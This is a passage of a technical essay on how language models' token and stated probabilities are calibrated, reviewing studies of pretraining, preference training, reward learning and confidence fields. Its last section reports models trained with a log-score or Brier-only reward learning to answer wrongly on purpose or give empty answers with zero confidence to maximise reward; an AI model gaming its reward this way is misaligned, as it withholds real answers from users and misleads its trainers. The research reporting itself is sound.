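Researchers first saw the effect in multiple-choice tests, where one token is the whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues credit *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) with some of the early evidence. Base models' probabilities for the letters A to D were often calibrated, and training on human feedback often made their calibration worse. Researchers were less sure what to expect when a model answers in its own words.

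The pretraining loss rewards matching the training text, even where that text is wrong. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions. A base model that repeats these misconceptions as often as people do has a low loss but answers the questions incorrectly, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to be calibrated on them.

### Grouping outputs by meaning

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues group such strings with a function B, which takes a question and an output and returns the output's group. The probability of a group is the total probability of the outputs in it. The model's confidence is the probability of its most probable group, and its answer is right if the reference answer falls in that group. The model is calibrated with respect to B if its confidence matches how often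 its answer is right.

B can be any function, and a model may be calibrated for one grouping but not for another. The theory tries to explain which groupings work. It has three steps, and only the first has a full proof:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment to its largest group lowers the loss | Proved |
| Pretraining finds every such adjustment that is easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result |
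| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjectured, with a proof that they need little extra computation |

**Calibration and loss.** The adjustments in question multiply the probability of every output in the largest group by a factor e^t and then rescale. The number t can depend on the model's confidence c but on nothing else about the question. If the largest group is right a fraction a of the time at that confidence, the average loss changes by

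```
ln(1 − c + c × e^t) − a × t
```

At t = 0, the slope of this curve is c − a. The curve is convex, so the loss is at its minimum if the slope is zero. Some adjustment therefore lowers the loss if and only if c and a differ at some level of confidence. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best factor is 9/14, which again lowers the loss by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model "locally loss-optimal" if no adjustment in a given family lowers its loss, so the theorem is that a model is calibrated if and only if it is locally loss-optimal.

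A version of the proof also covers models that are only roughly calibrated. If a model's ECE is 0.1 (measured without bins), some adjustment to its probabilities would lower its log loss by at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 per answer.

The theorem does not show that training reaches such an optimum. For an answer of ten tokens, a reduction in loss of 0.023 is only about 0.002 per token, so pretraining would have to find quite small improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it does when the adjustment is easy to learn. They cite *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2024) as support, which proves something similar in a simpler setting. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments can further lower the loss of a network that minimises it among somewhat larger networks.

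The assumption also fits a difference between language models and image classifiers, some of which are badly overconfident. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training even as the loss on new images rises.

**Making the adjustment one token at a time.** A language model can change the probability of a whole answer only through its next-token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted probabilities are

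```
new p(token)  ∝  old p(token) × [ 1 + (e^t − 1) × g ]
```

where g is the probability that the finished answer will fall in the largest group if this token comes next. It plays the same part here as future validity does in masking. Take the factor of 9/14 and the question about France. If the first token is "Paris", g is 1. If it is "Berlin", g is 0. If it is "The", the answer is still open and g is 0.7. After rescaling, the probability of "Paris" is multiplied by 0.86 and that of "Berlin" by 1.33, while "The" keeps its probability and the adjustment comes later in the sentence.

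Given g, the rest is a very small computation. The hard part is obtaining g, because the model must predict how its own sentence is likely to end before writing it. It can do this without the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated on familiar questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the groups.

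### The experiments

They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from the data sets TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, the last of which is mostly competition-level mathematics. They prompted the models to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. For each question, they drew 50 samples at temperature 1. They grouped the short and step-by-step answers to mathematical questions by simple text matching, and used another language model to extract and compare the rest.

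Base models were well calibrated on direct answers, and those with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as large ones. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. These results support the theory that calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, not on how many questions it gets right. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

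Comparing three related models helps separate the effects of different training stages: the base model Mistral-7B, a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, the usual form of instruction tuning), and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO, a form of preference alignment). The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was poorly calibrated. SFT still uses log loss on the text itself, so according to the theory, a model can remain calibrated after it.

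Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how well models could predict their own answers. They took five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and, for each style of response, trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of the frozen model. The adapter had to give immediately the final answer that the original model would have reached, right or wrong. Where it came close to the original model's distribution of answers on new GSM8K questions, the original model was also well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences. The evidence is only 15 cases on one data set, and most of the contrast is between reasoning and direct answers, so another effect of reasoning could explain much of it. The smallest model's sentence answers are a useful exception because they show the same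 link between prediction and calibration without any step-by-step reasoning.

### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematical problems were poorly calibrated. Their answers were right more often than their confidence suggested, whereas most chat models were overconfident.

Suppose that 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer to a word problem and the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The confidence in the most common answer is 0.6. But if the samples behave like this on every problem, the most common answer is almost always right, so the accuracy is close to 1. The confidence is lower than the accuracy because scattered errors reduce the confidence but rarely change which answer is most common.

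To correct this, the model would have to raise the probability of reasoning that ends in 72, starting with the first token, before it has worked out the answer. It can't do this if it needs the reasoning to find the answer, and that need is also why reasoning improves accuracy.

Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K too, but overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2.

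### What a reward of 1 or 0 does

Reinforcement learning often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that for a certain kind of ticket, `true` is right 70% of the time and `false` 30%, and the model has no way to tell these tickets apart. If it answers `true` with probability s, its average reward is

```
0.7 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4 × s
```

This is a straight line, and its highest point is at s = 1. Log loss on the same tickets is lowest at s = 0.7:

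| Probability of `true` | Average reward | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.70 | infinite |

The average reward is the same as the linear score, the improper rule that Gneiting and Raftery warned about. If `true` were right only 51% of the time, the average reward would be 0.49 + 0.02s, and the best policy would still be to answer `true` every time. A fully trained model would give its verdict a probability of 1 whether that verdict was nearly certain or barely better than chance.

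The usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model stops the probability short of 1. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from a model that started at 0.7, the best odds for `true` are

```
s / (1 − s) = (0.7 / 0.3) × e^(0.4 / β)
```

With β = 0.1, s is 0.992. The same calculation raises a calibrated probability of 0.6 to 0.917 and one of 0.9 to 0.99996. The probabilities are badly inflated but keep their order, so in this idealised case a recalibration curve could correct them. Real training changes shared weights instead of solving for each kind of ticket separately, so it may not preserve the order.

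The argument also holds for long outputs. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the average reward as the total probability of all correct outputs, which is highest when wrong outputs have zero probability. Any mixture of correct outputs earns this maximum, so their claim that every optimum puts all the probability on one output is too strong. They then trained Qwen3-8B on mathematical problems with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one relative to the group. On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, which is ECE counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy, was already high at 0.312 before this training and rose to 0.362.

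The training algorithm can cause overconfidence even when the reward is proper. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events and rewarded them by log likelihood. Models trained with GRPO were highly overconfident, while those trained with two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, were well calibrated. The cause was that GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of its group. (Other rewards aim to improve the calibration of sampled answers, as in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026).)

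### Why preference training has a similar effect

DPO does use a log loss, but the event it predicts is which of two responses someone will prefer. If the people ranking the responses prefer `true` to `false` on 70% of these tickets, the loss is lowest when

```
new odds of true = old odds × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1 / β)
```

Here β again controls how far the model may move. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds grow by a factor of about 4,800. A model that started with a 0.7 probability of writing `true` ends above 0.9999, even though its implied forecast of the preference is perfectly calibrated at 70%.

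The preferences themselves can also worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense summarise two explanations from 2025. Leng and colleagues found that reward models, which score responses during preference training, often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues describe a "preference collapse", in which the model stops assigning probability to alternatives that might be correct.

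### Tests from 2026

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. The study also ran each tuned model with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, to test whether the format caused any loss of calibration. It calculated ECE from the probabilities of all four answer options.

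| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

In every pair, the tuned model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), by 0.158 on average, and more than four fifths of the increase came from the training rather than the template. Accuracy on the exam also rose in every pair, by about five percentage points on average.

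The developers of the open model OLMo 2 published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so calibration can be measured stage by stage. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured ECE on TriviaQA using the average token probability of each response. ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. It was 0.027 when the base model scored the final model's responses. On this measure, most of the increase in ECE came with SFT, which doesn't fit the Mistral comparison well. One reason may be that an average token probability is not the probability of an answer. Also, log loss rewards calibration only on the text in the training set, and polished responses may not much resemble a model's own uncertain answers.

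Base-model scores are not reliable on every dataset. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, two other sets of factual questions, scoring with the base model roughly halved ECE but still left it at 0.23 and 0.21.

Tan and colleagues also found that much of the lost calibration could be recovered. They fitted a single linear map from the final model's last-layer activations to the base model's, without using any correct answers. Probabilities from the mapped activations had an ECE of 0.031 on TriviaQA. Temperature scaling with labelled answers reached 0.029 without changing the activations. At least for these questions, later training had distorted the model's information about its own reliability without destroying it.

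*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for models choosing an answer letter under structured decoding, which is similar to choosing from a schema's listed options. Many instruction-tuned models, though not the Mistral models, put nearly all the probability on one letter for every question. Such a model's confidence is nearly constant, so its ECE can be very low by chance, and recalibration has almost no variation to work with.

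Models trained to reason differed by developer. The probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral collapsed in the same way, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed more spread out and fairly well calibrated. Müller and colleagues suggest that the latter two models consider several options in their reasoning, but can't test this without knowing how each developer trained its models. The result may also depend on the task. In tests on word problems, Ma, Schell and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's answer tokens had probabilities close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

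In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues asked tuned models and reasoning models to write long answers to scientific and mathematical questions, and measured how often ten samples agreed. Of four confidence measures, only agreement tracked accuracy well, and they describe this as extending Nakkiran and colleagues' finding to long reasoning. But their main statistic is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even when a model is poorly calibrated. If answers given with 0.5 confidence were right 70% of the time and answers given with 0.7 confidence were right 90%, the correlation would be perfect but the model would be underconfident. The experiment also left out base models, so it doesn't test the prediction about pretraining.

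Agreement between runs can also overstate how likely an answer is to be correct, if a model's wrong runs tend to reach the same wrong answer. The underconfidence of base models depends on their errors scattering across different answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same model with and without a reasoning chain, at two sizes and on five benchmarks, and found that reasoning concentrates errors.

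### What the theory covers when a schema is in use

A schema also groups outputs. All records with `"urgent": true` form one group, whatever their stated reason, so the field probability is a group probability in Nakkiran and colleagues' sense. If the company used a base model with no mask on familiar questions, it would have some theoretical reason to expect this probability to be calibrated. In practice, each of these conditions can fail.

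The theorem concerns the model's own distribution, which the mask changes. On the ticket in the earlier example, the mask raised the probability of `true` from 0.45 to 0.90. If the 0.50 that the mask removed was all on `null`, the value for tickets too vague to judge, and the unmasked probabilities were accurate, then experienced agents would call 45 of 100 such tickets urgent, 5 not urgent and 50 too vague. The 0.90 would be accurate for the 50 tickets that someone can judge, but the verdict `true` would match the agents on only 45 of the 100.

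It is harder to check whether a model is familiar with the task. Public trivia questions resemble much of what a model reads in pretraining, but a company's private definition of "urgent" may appear nowhere in that text. If it doesn't, the model has had no chance to learn how often its judgments agree with those of the company's agents. Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples in every prompt, which helps show a model what kind of answer to give, but their results don't show how well this would work for an in-house label.

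If "reason" comes before "urgent", the verdict may also be hard to predict from the ticket alone. A company running an open model could test this without labelled tickets by sampling 50 records for each ticket, training a small adapter to give the verdict immediately, and comparing the adapter's probabilities on new tickets with how often each verdict appears in their sampled records. A poor match would be a warning sign of miscalibration, though the evidence for that link comes only from GSM8K.

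For a field with several options, the theory covers only the calibration of the top answer. If the model gives "billing" 0.6 and "security breach" 0.1, there is a reason to expect the 0.6 to be accurate but not the 0.1. Calibrating the whole list would involve a separate adjustment for every possible list of probabilities, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this family of adjustments is too large for pretraining to learn. The company therefore has to check the breach probability against its own tickets, even if its model has had no post-training.

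## Reading a probability from tokens or asking the model to state it

The support company can get a probability for a verdict by looking up the probability of the verdict's tokens, or by adding a "confidence" field where the model writes a number. Wagner and Abend argue that the written number is the theoretically sound choice for questions about the world. The best reply is that anyone with labelled examples can measure whether token probabilities match observed frequencies, so the choice doesn't have to rest on theory.

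### Three tasks with different ideal outputs

Wagner and Abend distinguish between estimating a distribution of text, predicting the best answer, and estimating the probability of an event. They use the example of a biased coin, which we can suppose lands heads 70% of the time.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, an ideal estimator of the event outputs the number 0.7. An ideal text model that continues the sentence "The coin landed on" gives each word the probability with which writers use it there, so "heads" might get 0.85 if writers favour it out of habit. An ideal predictor gives "heads" a probability of 1, because calling heads on every toss is right 70% of the time, while calling it at random on 70% of tosses is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The text model and the predictor are both correct for their tasks, although neither gives the word "heads" the coin's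 probability of 0.7.

A small change to the prompt can change the task. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" comes next in ordinary text. If the prompt quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided "are" is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend criticise a 2023 study that treated the difference between the two probabilities as a defect in the models.

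Text can contain the right frequencies for an event if the writer saw the outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the prompt makes clear that a witness watched it land and always reports the result. An ideal text model then gives "heads" a probability of 0.7. The model's probability can differ from the coin's if the witness lies, sees badly, or omits what seems too obvious to mention.

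If the speaker has not seen the outcome, the answer also depends on how the speaker chooses what to say. Wagner and Abend write this as a sum over possible strategies:

```
p("heads" | prompt) = sum over strategies f of
                      p(f | prompt) × p(f produces "heads")
```

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and 60% of speakers always name the likelier side while the other 40% guess in proportion to the odds. The probability of the answer "heads" is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. It would be 0.7 only if all the speakers knew the coin's bias and guessed in proportion to it, and anyone who wants to be right has a reason not to guess that way.

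This conflict disappears when the prompt asks for the probability itself. The most accurate response is then a number such as "0.7", so a model that always gives its best answer also gives the probability the user wants. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction. For the same reason, they consider it a category error to call answer tokens overconfident. If a model's best guess at someone's birth date has a 30% chance of being right, the model should still give that date every time, so good training would produce a token probability near 1.

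The conference version, *Position*, states the conclusion more strongly than the preprint. Its abstract calls explicit reporting "the only theoretically sound method", while the preprint calls it "a theoretically sound method" and makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator.

Tests of current models fit the first half of the argument, that the probabilities of answer tokens need not follow those of events. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model on ten prompts about chance. When told to flip a coin, both models answered "Heads" every time, with a token probability of about 1.0, and calling the coin fair lowered this only to 0.999 and 0.998. For a six-sided die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair. These prompts asked for a random draw, so the ideal probabilities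 were 0.5 for "Heads" and 0.17 for "4", although always answering "Heads" would be as good as any other guess if the task were to predict a fair coin.

### The case for token probabilities

The company can recalibrate token probabilities on labelled tickets and use the result without a theory of where the original numbers came from, because probabilities are useful if they match observed frequencies.

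Nakkiran and colleagues found that many base models need no correction on familiar questions, which strengthens this reply. Their prompts contained questions and worked examples, a format that Wagner and Abend classify as response prediction. On Wagner and Abend's account, the models should have concentrated probability on their best guesses, but they mostly didn't.

The witness case suggests why. People who write quiz answers usually know them, so this text is mostly faithful reports. A model that has learned only some of the facts gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability over the answers it can't rule out, in proportion to how often each is right. If this explanation is right, results should be worse where the training text consists of guesses, such as old predictions about elections or share prices.

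Post-training weakens the reply, but recalibration can still correct inflated probabilities as long as the rewards haven't pushed them all to nearly 1. A fitted curve is also arguably a "separately trained probability estimator", which the preprint allows.

The two sides therefore disagree less than the phrase "category error" suggests. Both can accept that reward training concentrates probability on one answer. Wagner and Abend hold that after such training, a match between token probabilities and correctness would be a coincidence, so nobody should rely on it or treat its absence as a fault. The empirical side holds that a measured match is worth using. The practical question is how well that match holds when the prompt, model version or customers change.

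### Correctness and events

The argument also runs together two targets, the chance that the model's answer is right and the chance that an event happens.

For a yes-or-no event, the probability of "yes" is one minus the probability of "no". In the earlier example of customers who may cancel, the company could recalibrate the 0.98 on "no" to 0.70, which gives a cancellation rate of 0.30.

However, that 0.30 is an average over a group of customers. Suppose half of them have a 10% chance of cancelling and the other half a 50% chance, and the model answers "no" with probability 0.98 for all of them. The recalibrated probability is then correct on average across the group but wrong for each customer. If a company needs the probability of an option other than the top answer, such as a security breach, or a range for the repair time, it can ask the model for those numbers directly, though it would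 need to test whether they are accurate.

### How a "confidence" field gets its number

A model generates the digits in a "confidence" field like any other text, but the calibration of base models gives little reason to trust those digits. In the comments on dynomight's *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), a reader called Sune pointed out that pretraining rewards a model for writing "90%" where people would write it. The model's "90%" statements would therefore come true 90% of the time only if those people were calibrated. Another reader added that if people round to the nearest 10%, the model will learn to round too.

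Models do round the confidence they state. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight different values across the data set, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95, which leaves few possible cut-offs. To reach 98% accuracy on the remaining reviews, a user had to set aside the 39.7% with the lowest confidence, because the next lower cut-off set aside 23.6% and fell just short.

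The model has a probability for every digit it could have written, and averaging over them gives a finer number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, stop the output after "0." and rescale the probabilities of the ten digits to sum to 1. If P(d) is the probability of digit d, the averaged confidence is

```
c = sum over d from 0 to 9 of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)
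```

The 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range, since a number that starts with 0.8 could be anything from 0.80 to 0.89. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3, and 7 and 5 a probability of 0.1 each, then

```
c = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.86
```

The formula can only return values between 0.05 and 0.95, and it ignores answers of 1.0. If a model writes only one decimal place, so that 0.9 stands for exactly 0.9, the formula's result is also 0.05 too high.

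Merdjanovska and colleagues use two digits. They multiply the average first digit by 10 and add the average second digit. This is an approximation, because the second digit depends on the first and an interface reports second-digit probabilities only for the first digit the model wrote. Suppose the model writes 95 in 60% of cases and 80 in the other 40%. The true average is 89, but the method gives 91 if the model wrote 95 and 86 if it wrote 80. These errors are small compared with the gain in resolution. On the film reviews, the method produced 630 distinct values, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the reviews.

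The spread of P(d) measures how much the model's stated probability varies, while the stated value itself expresses how uncertain the event is. If the model writes 0.5 every time for a fair coin, the spread is zero, although the outcome of the toss is as uncertain as it can be. If it writes 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is wide. Some of the variation may reflect real uncertainty about the right probability, and some may only reflect a choice between two common numbers such as 0.9 and 0.95. Likewise, the logprob of the digits in a "confidence" field is not a second estimate of whether the verdict is correct, because a token probability of 0.99 on "0.6" only means that the model was almost certain to write 0.6.

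### How accurate untrained stated probabilities are

In early tests, stated probabilities were too extreme. In 2023, dynomight had GPT-4 forecast 5,000 questions from the prediction site Manifold. Events that it gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and events that it gave an 80% chance happened 60–75% of the time.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with each model giving its answers and probabilities in JSON. The models gave their favoured answers an average probability of 88%, but 79% of those answers were right. The error depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they averaged 58.6%, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

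One of the six sets, LifeEval, tests event probabilities directly. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the actual probability for each guess, so the stated one can be checked without waiting for outcomes or grouping questions. As the margin widened from 1 year to 20, the models' average stated probability rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the actual figure rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

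Models trained to reason did much better on this test. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between their stated probabilities and the actual ones was 0.94, compared with 0.48. They also rounded less, giving multiples of 5% in 61% of their answers, compared with 91%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the life tables may have been in their training data, but the gap is large and suggests that models state more sensible probabilities as they get better at working them out.

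Results are worse when a model must judge whether its own reasoning has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues sampled ten solutions per mathematical problem from three open models released in 2025 and 2026. The stated confidences clustered at the same few high values whether the solution was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. The form of the request also matters. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, a 2026 study, compared three ways of expressing doubt in scenarios where a model should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number.

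Wagner and Abend take the overconfidence of answer tokens as evidence that these tokens were never meant to express correctness. But stated probabilities are meant to express it and are often overconfident too, so overconfidence alone can't show that a category error is the cause. Wagner and Abend regard poor stated probabilities as a limit of current models that ordinary post-training could remove, but they think token probabilities would need a different training objective.

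### Direct comparisons

Early comparisons gave conflicting results. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated probabilities were better calibrated than their token-based ones. In 2024, Gu and colleagues found the reverse on health questions, especially for smaller models, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025).

Newer results are also mixed. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several scores for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification tasks. Cost is relative to producing the label alone.

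| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.223 | 0.482 | 1.0 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.283 | 0.623 | 1.0 |
| Stated | 0.235 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Stated, averaged over digits | 0.234 | 0.670 | 1.7 |
| Stated, average of repeated samples | 0.238 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
| Stated for the two best guesses | 0.202 | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four runs | 0.296 | 0.573 | 4.0 |

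Stated confidence beat the label's token probability on both measures, and asking for two guesses helped more than averaging over digits. But random numbers had a lower ECE than all but one of the scores. All of these scores would need recalibration before being used as probabilities.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that such rankings can depend on where the researcher reads the token probability. They asked five open models questions from four data sets, requesting a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Keeping each answer and its stated probability fixed, they then computed the answer's token probability in different contexts, as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and data set.

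| Score for the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than the token score taken after the bare question, but worse than the one taken after the original prompt. The two token scores have almost the same average ECE, but they err in opposite directions. After the bare question, the token score averaged 0.149, usually well below the models' accuracy. After the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above the accuracy in all 20 cases. In 8 of the 20 cases, changing the context reversed which score was better calibrated.

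Most of the change came from the instruction, and much less from the exact position of the answer. Kim and Kang also found that a recalibration curve fitted in one context didn't carry over to another, so a company that rewrites its prompt or adds a field to its schema should fit its curve again. They recommend reading token probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer. Logprobs that an interface returns with a record already meet this condition. Their models answered without reasoning first, so the results don't cover a schema in which "reason" comes before the verdict.

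They also inserted answers the model had not chosen, to test how much stated confidence depends on the answer itself. A correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. The two received the same number in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received the higher number in 22%. Wording had a larger effect than correctness, since the standard form of a correct answer received 0.152 more than a different accepted form of the same answer. This is a serious weakness for a company that wants to use one model's "confidence" field to check records from another.

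### Forecasts of growth that may stop

More capable models do not always state better probabilities, so the problem may not be only a limit of current models. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this in forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall. They asked up to 30 models for five quantiles of a future value, including the 90th percentile, which the outcome should exceed only one time in ten. They scored the forecasts with CRPS and ranked the models' capability by an index that combines many benchmarks.

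In a simulated strategy game, the more capable models forecast more accurately over the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurately over the longest (−0.42). The reversal came from the upper quantile. For quantities that often declined, the correlation for the 90th percentile fell from 0.78 to −0.57, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. The growth stopped after the more capable models had recognised it and raised their upper estimates to follow it.

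Simulated epidemics helped isolate the cause. The correlation was −0.62 when infections grew exponentially and then fell, but +0.61 when the series grew linearly and then fell. Within the Llama 3.1 family, larger size and post-training each made forecasts of exponential growth worse.

Every simulated epidemic turned downwards, which penalises a forecaster for assigning a reasonable probability to continued growth. Merrill and colleagues address this best with 1,339 measles seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, which they did not select by severity. In these seasons, the correlation was 0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. The correlation did not reverse in this way for influenza, which grows less explosively.

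The models received most of the real series as bare numbers, and naming the subject often helped. Among the 23 models tested both ways, adding one sentence that identified the measles figures as data on a communicable disease raised the twenty-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. Giving the country and start date for the COVID-19 data turned a negative correlation positive. A company that labels its data properly may therefore avoid much of the problem.

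The same forecasts can appear to get better or worse with model capability, depending on whether the score includes the size of the misses. When Merrill and colleagues converted the game forecasts into yes-or-no probabilities at a single threshold, more capable models scored better, with a correlation of 0.50. If the company asks only whether next week's ticket count will exceed today's, it won't see how far off the model's upper estimate is.

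Labels did not improve the forecasts of hyperinflation, even though the models identified the historical crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the test, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices when it forecast them from the late 1980s. It still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

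## Rewards and losses that train stated probabilities to match frequencies

A developer who has questions with known answers can train a model to write better probabilities. The developer scores the number in the "confidence" field with a proper scoring rule and trains the model to improve that score. Most work since 2025 differs in how it combines the score with a reward for the answer itself.

### One reward for the answer and the confidence

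When reinforcement learning pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, writes an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and then writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets z to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

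```
reward = z − (q − z)²
```

Suppose the verdict `true` has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model writes 0.7, it earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when the verdict is right and −0.7² = −0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it writes 1, it earns 1 or −1, for an average of 0.40. In general, if p is the chance that the answer is right,

```
average reward = p² − (q − p)²
```

Because the Brier score is proper, the best confidence is q = p. The average reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. The verdict `false`, with a 0.3 chance of being right, has an average reward of at most 0.09. The model does best by choosing the most probable answer and stating its true probability, so in theory calibration does not reduce accuracy.

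### Why the score should be bounded

This result depends on the scoring rule. With the log score instead of the Brier penalty, the best confidence to state is still p, but the model may get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The table shows the average reward when the model states its confidence honestly.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness with Brier score | Correctness with log score |
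|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right gets a higher reward by writing nonsense with a confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With the Brier penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it had perfect calibration but no right answers, because it answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time.

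The collapse did not happen on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. There the log score gave slightly lower accuracy than the Brier penalty (59.5% against 62.1%) and a slightly higher ECE (0.07 against 0.03). The model presumably never found the strategy of making deliberate errors, since many of these questions must have been hard enough for such errors to increase the reward. In the guessing game, the prompt offered −1, which made the strategy easy to find.

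A larger reward for correctness also reduces the danger of deliberate errors. With a reward of 5 instead of 1, a deliberate error has a higher expected score than the best answer only when that answer has less than about a 2% chance of being right. No finite reward removes the problem, because the log penalty has no upper limit. But if the developer clips the stated probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, the penalty can't exceed 6.9, and a reward of 6.9 for correctness is enough to remove it.

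Leaving out the correctness reward is much worse. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy and ECE were both zero. When they applied this training only to the discussion and confidence, and not to the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08.

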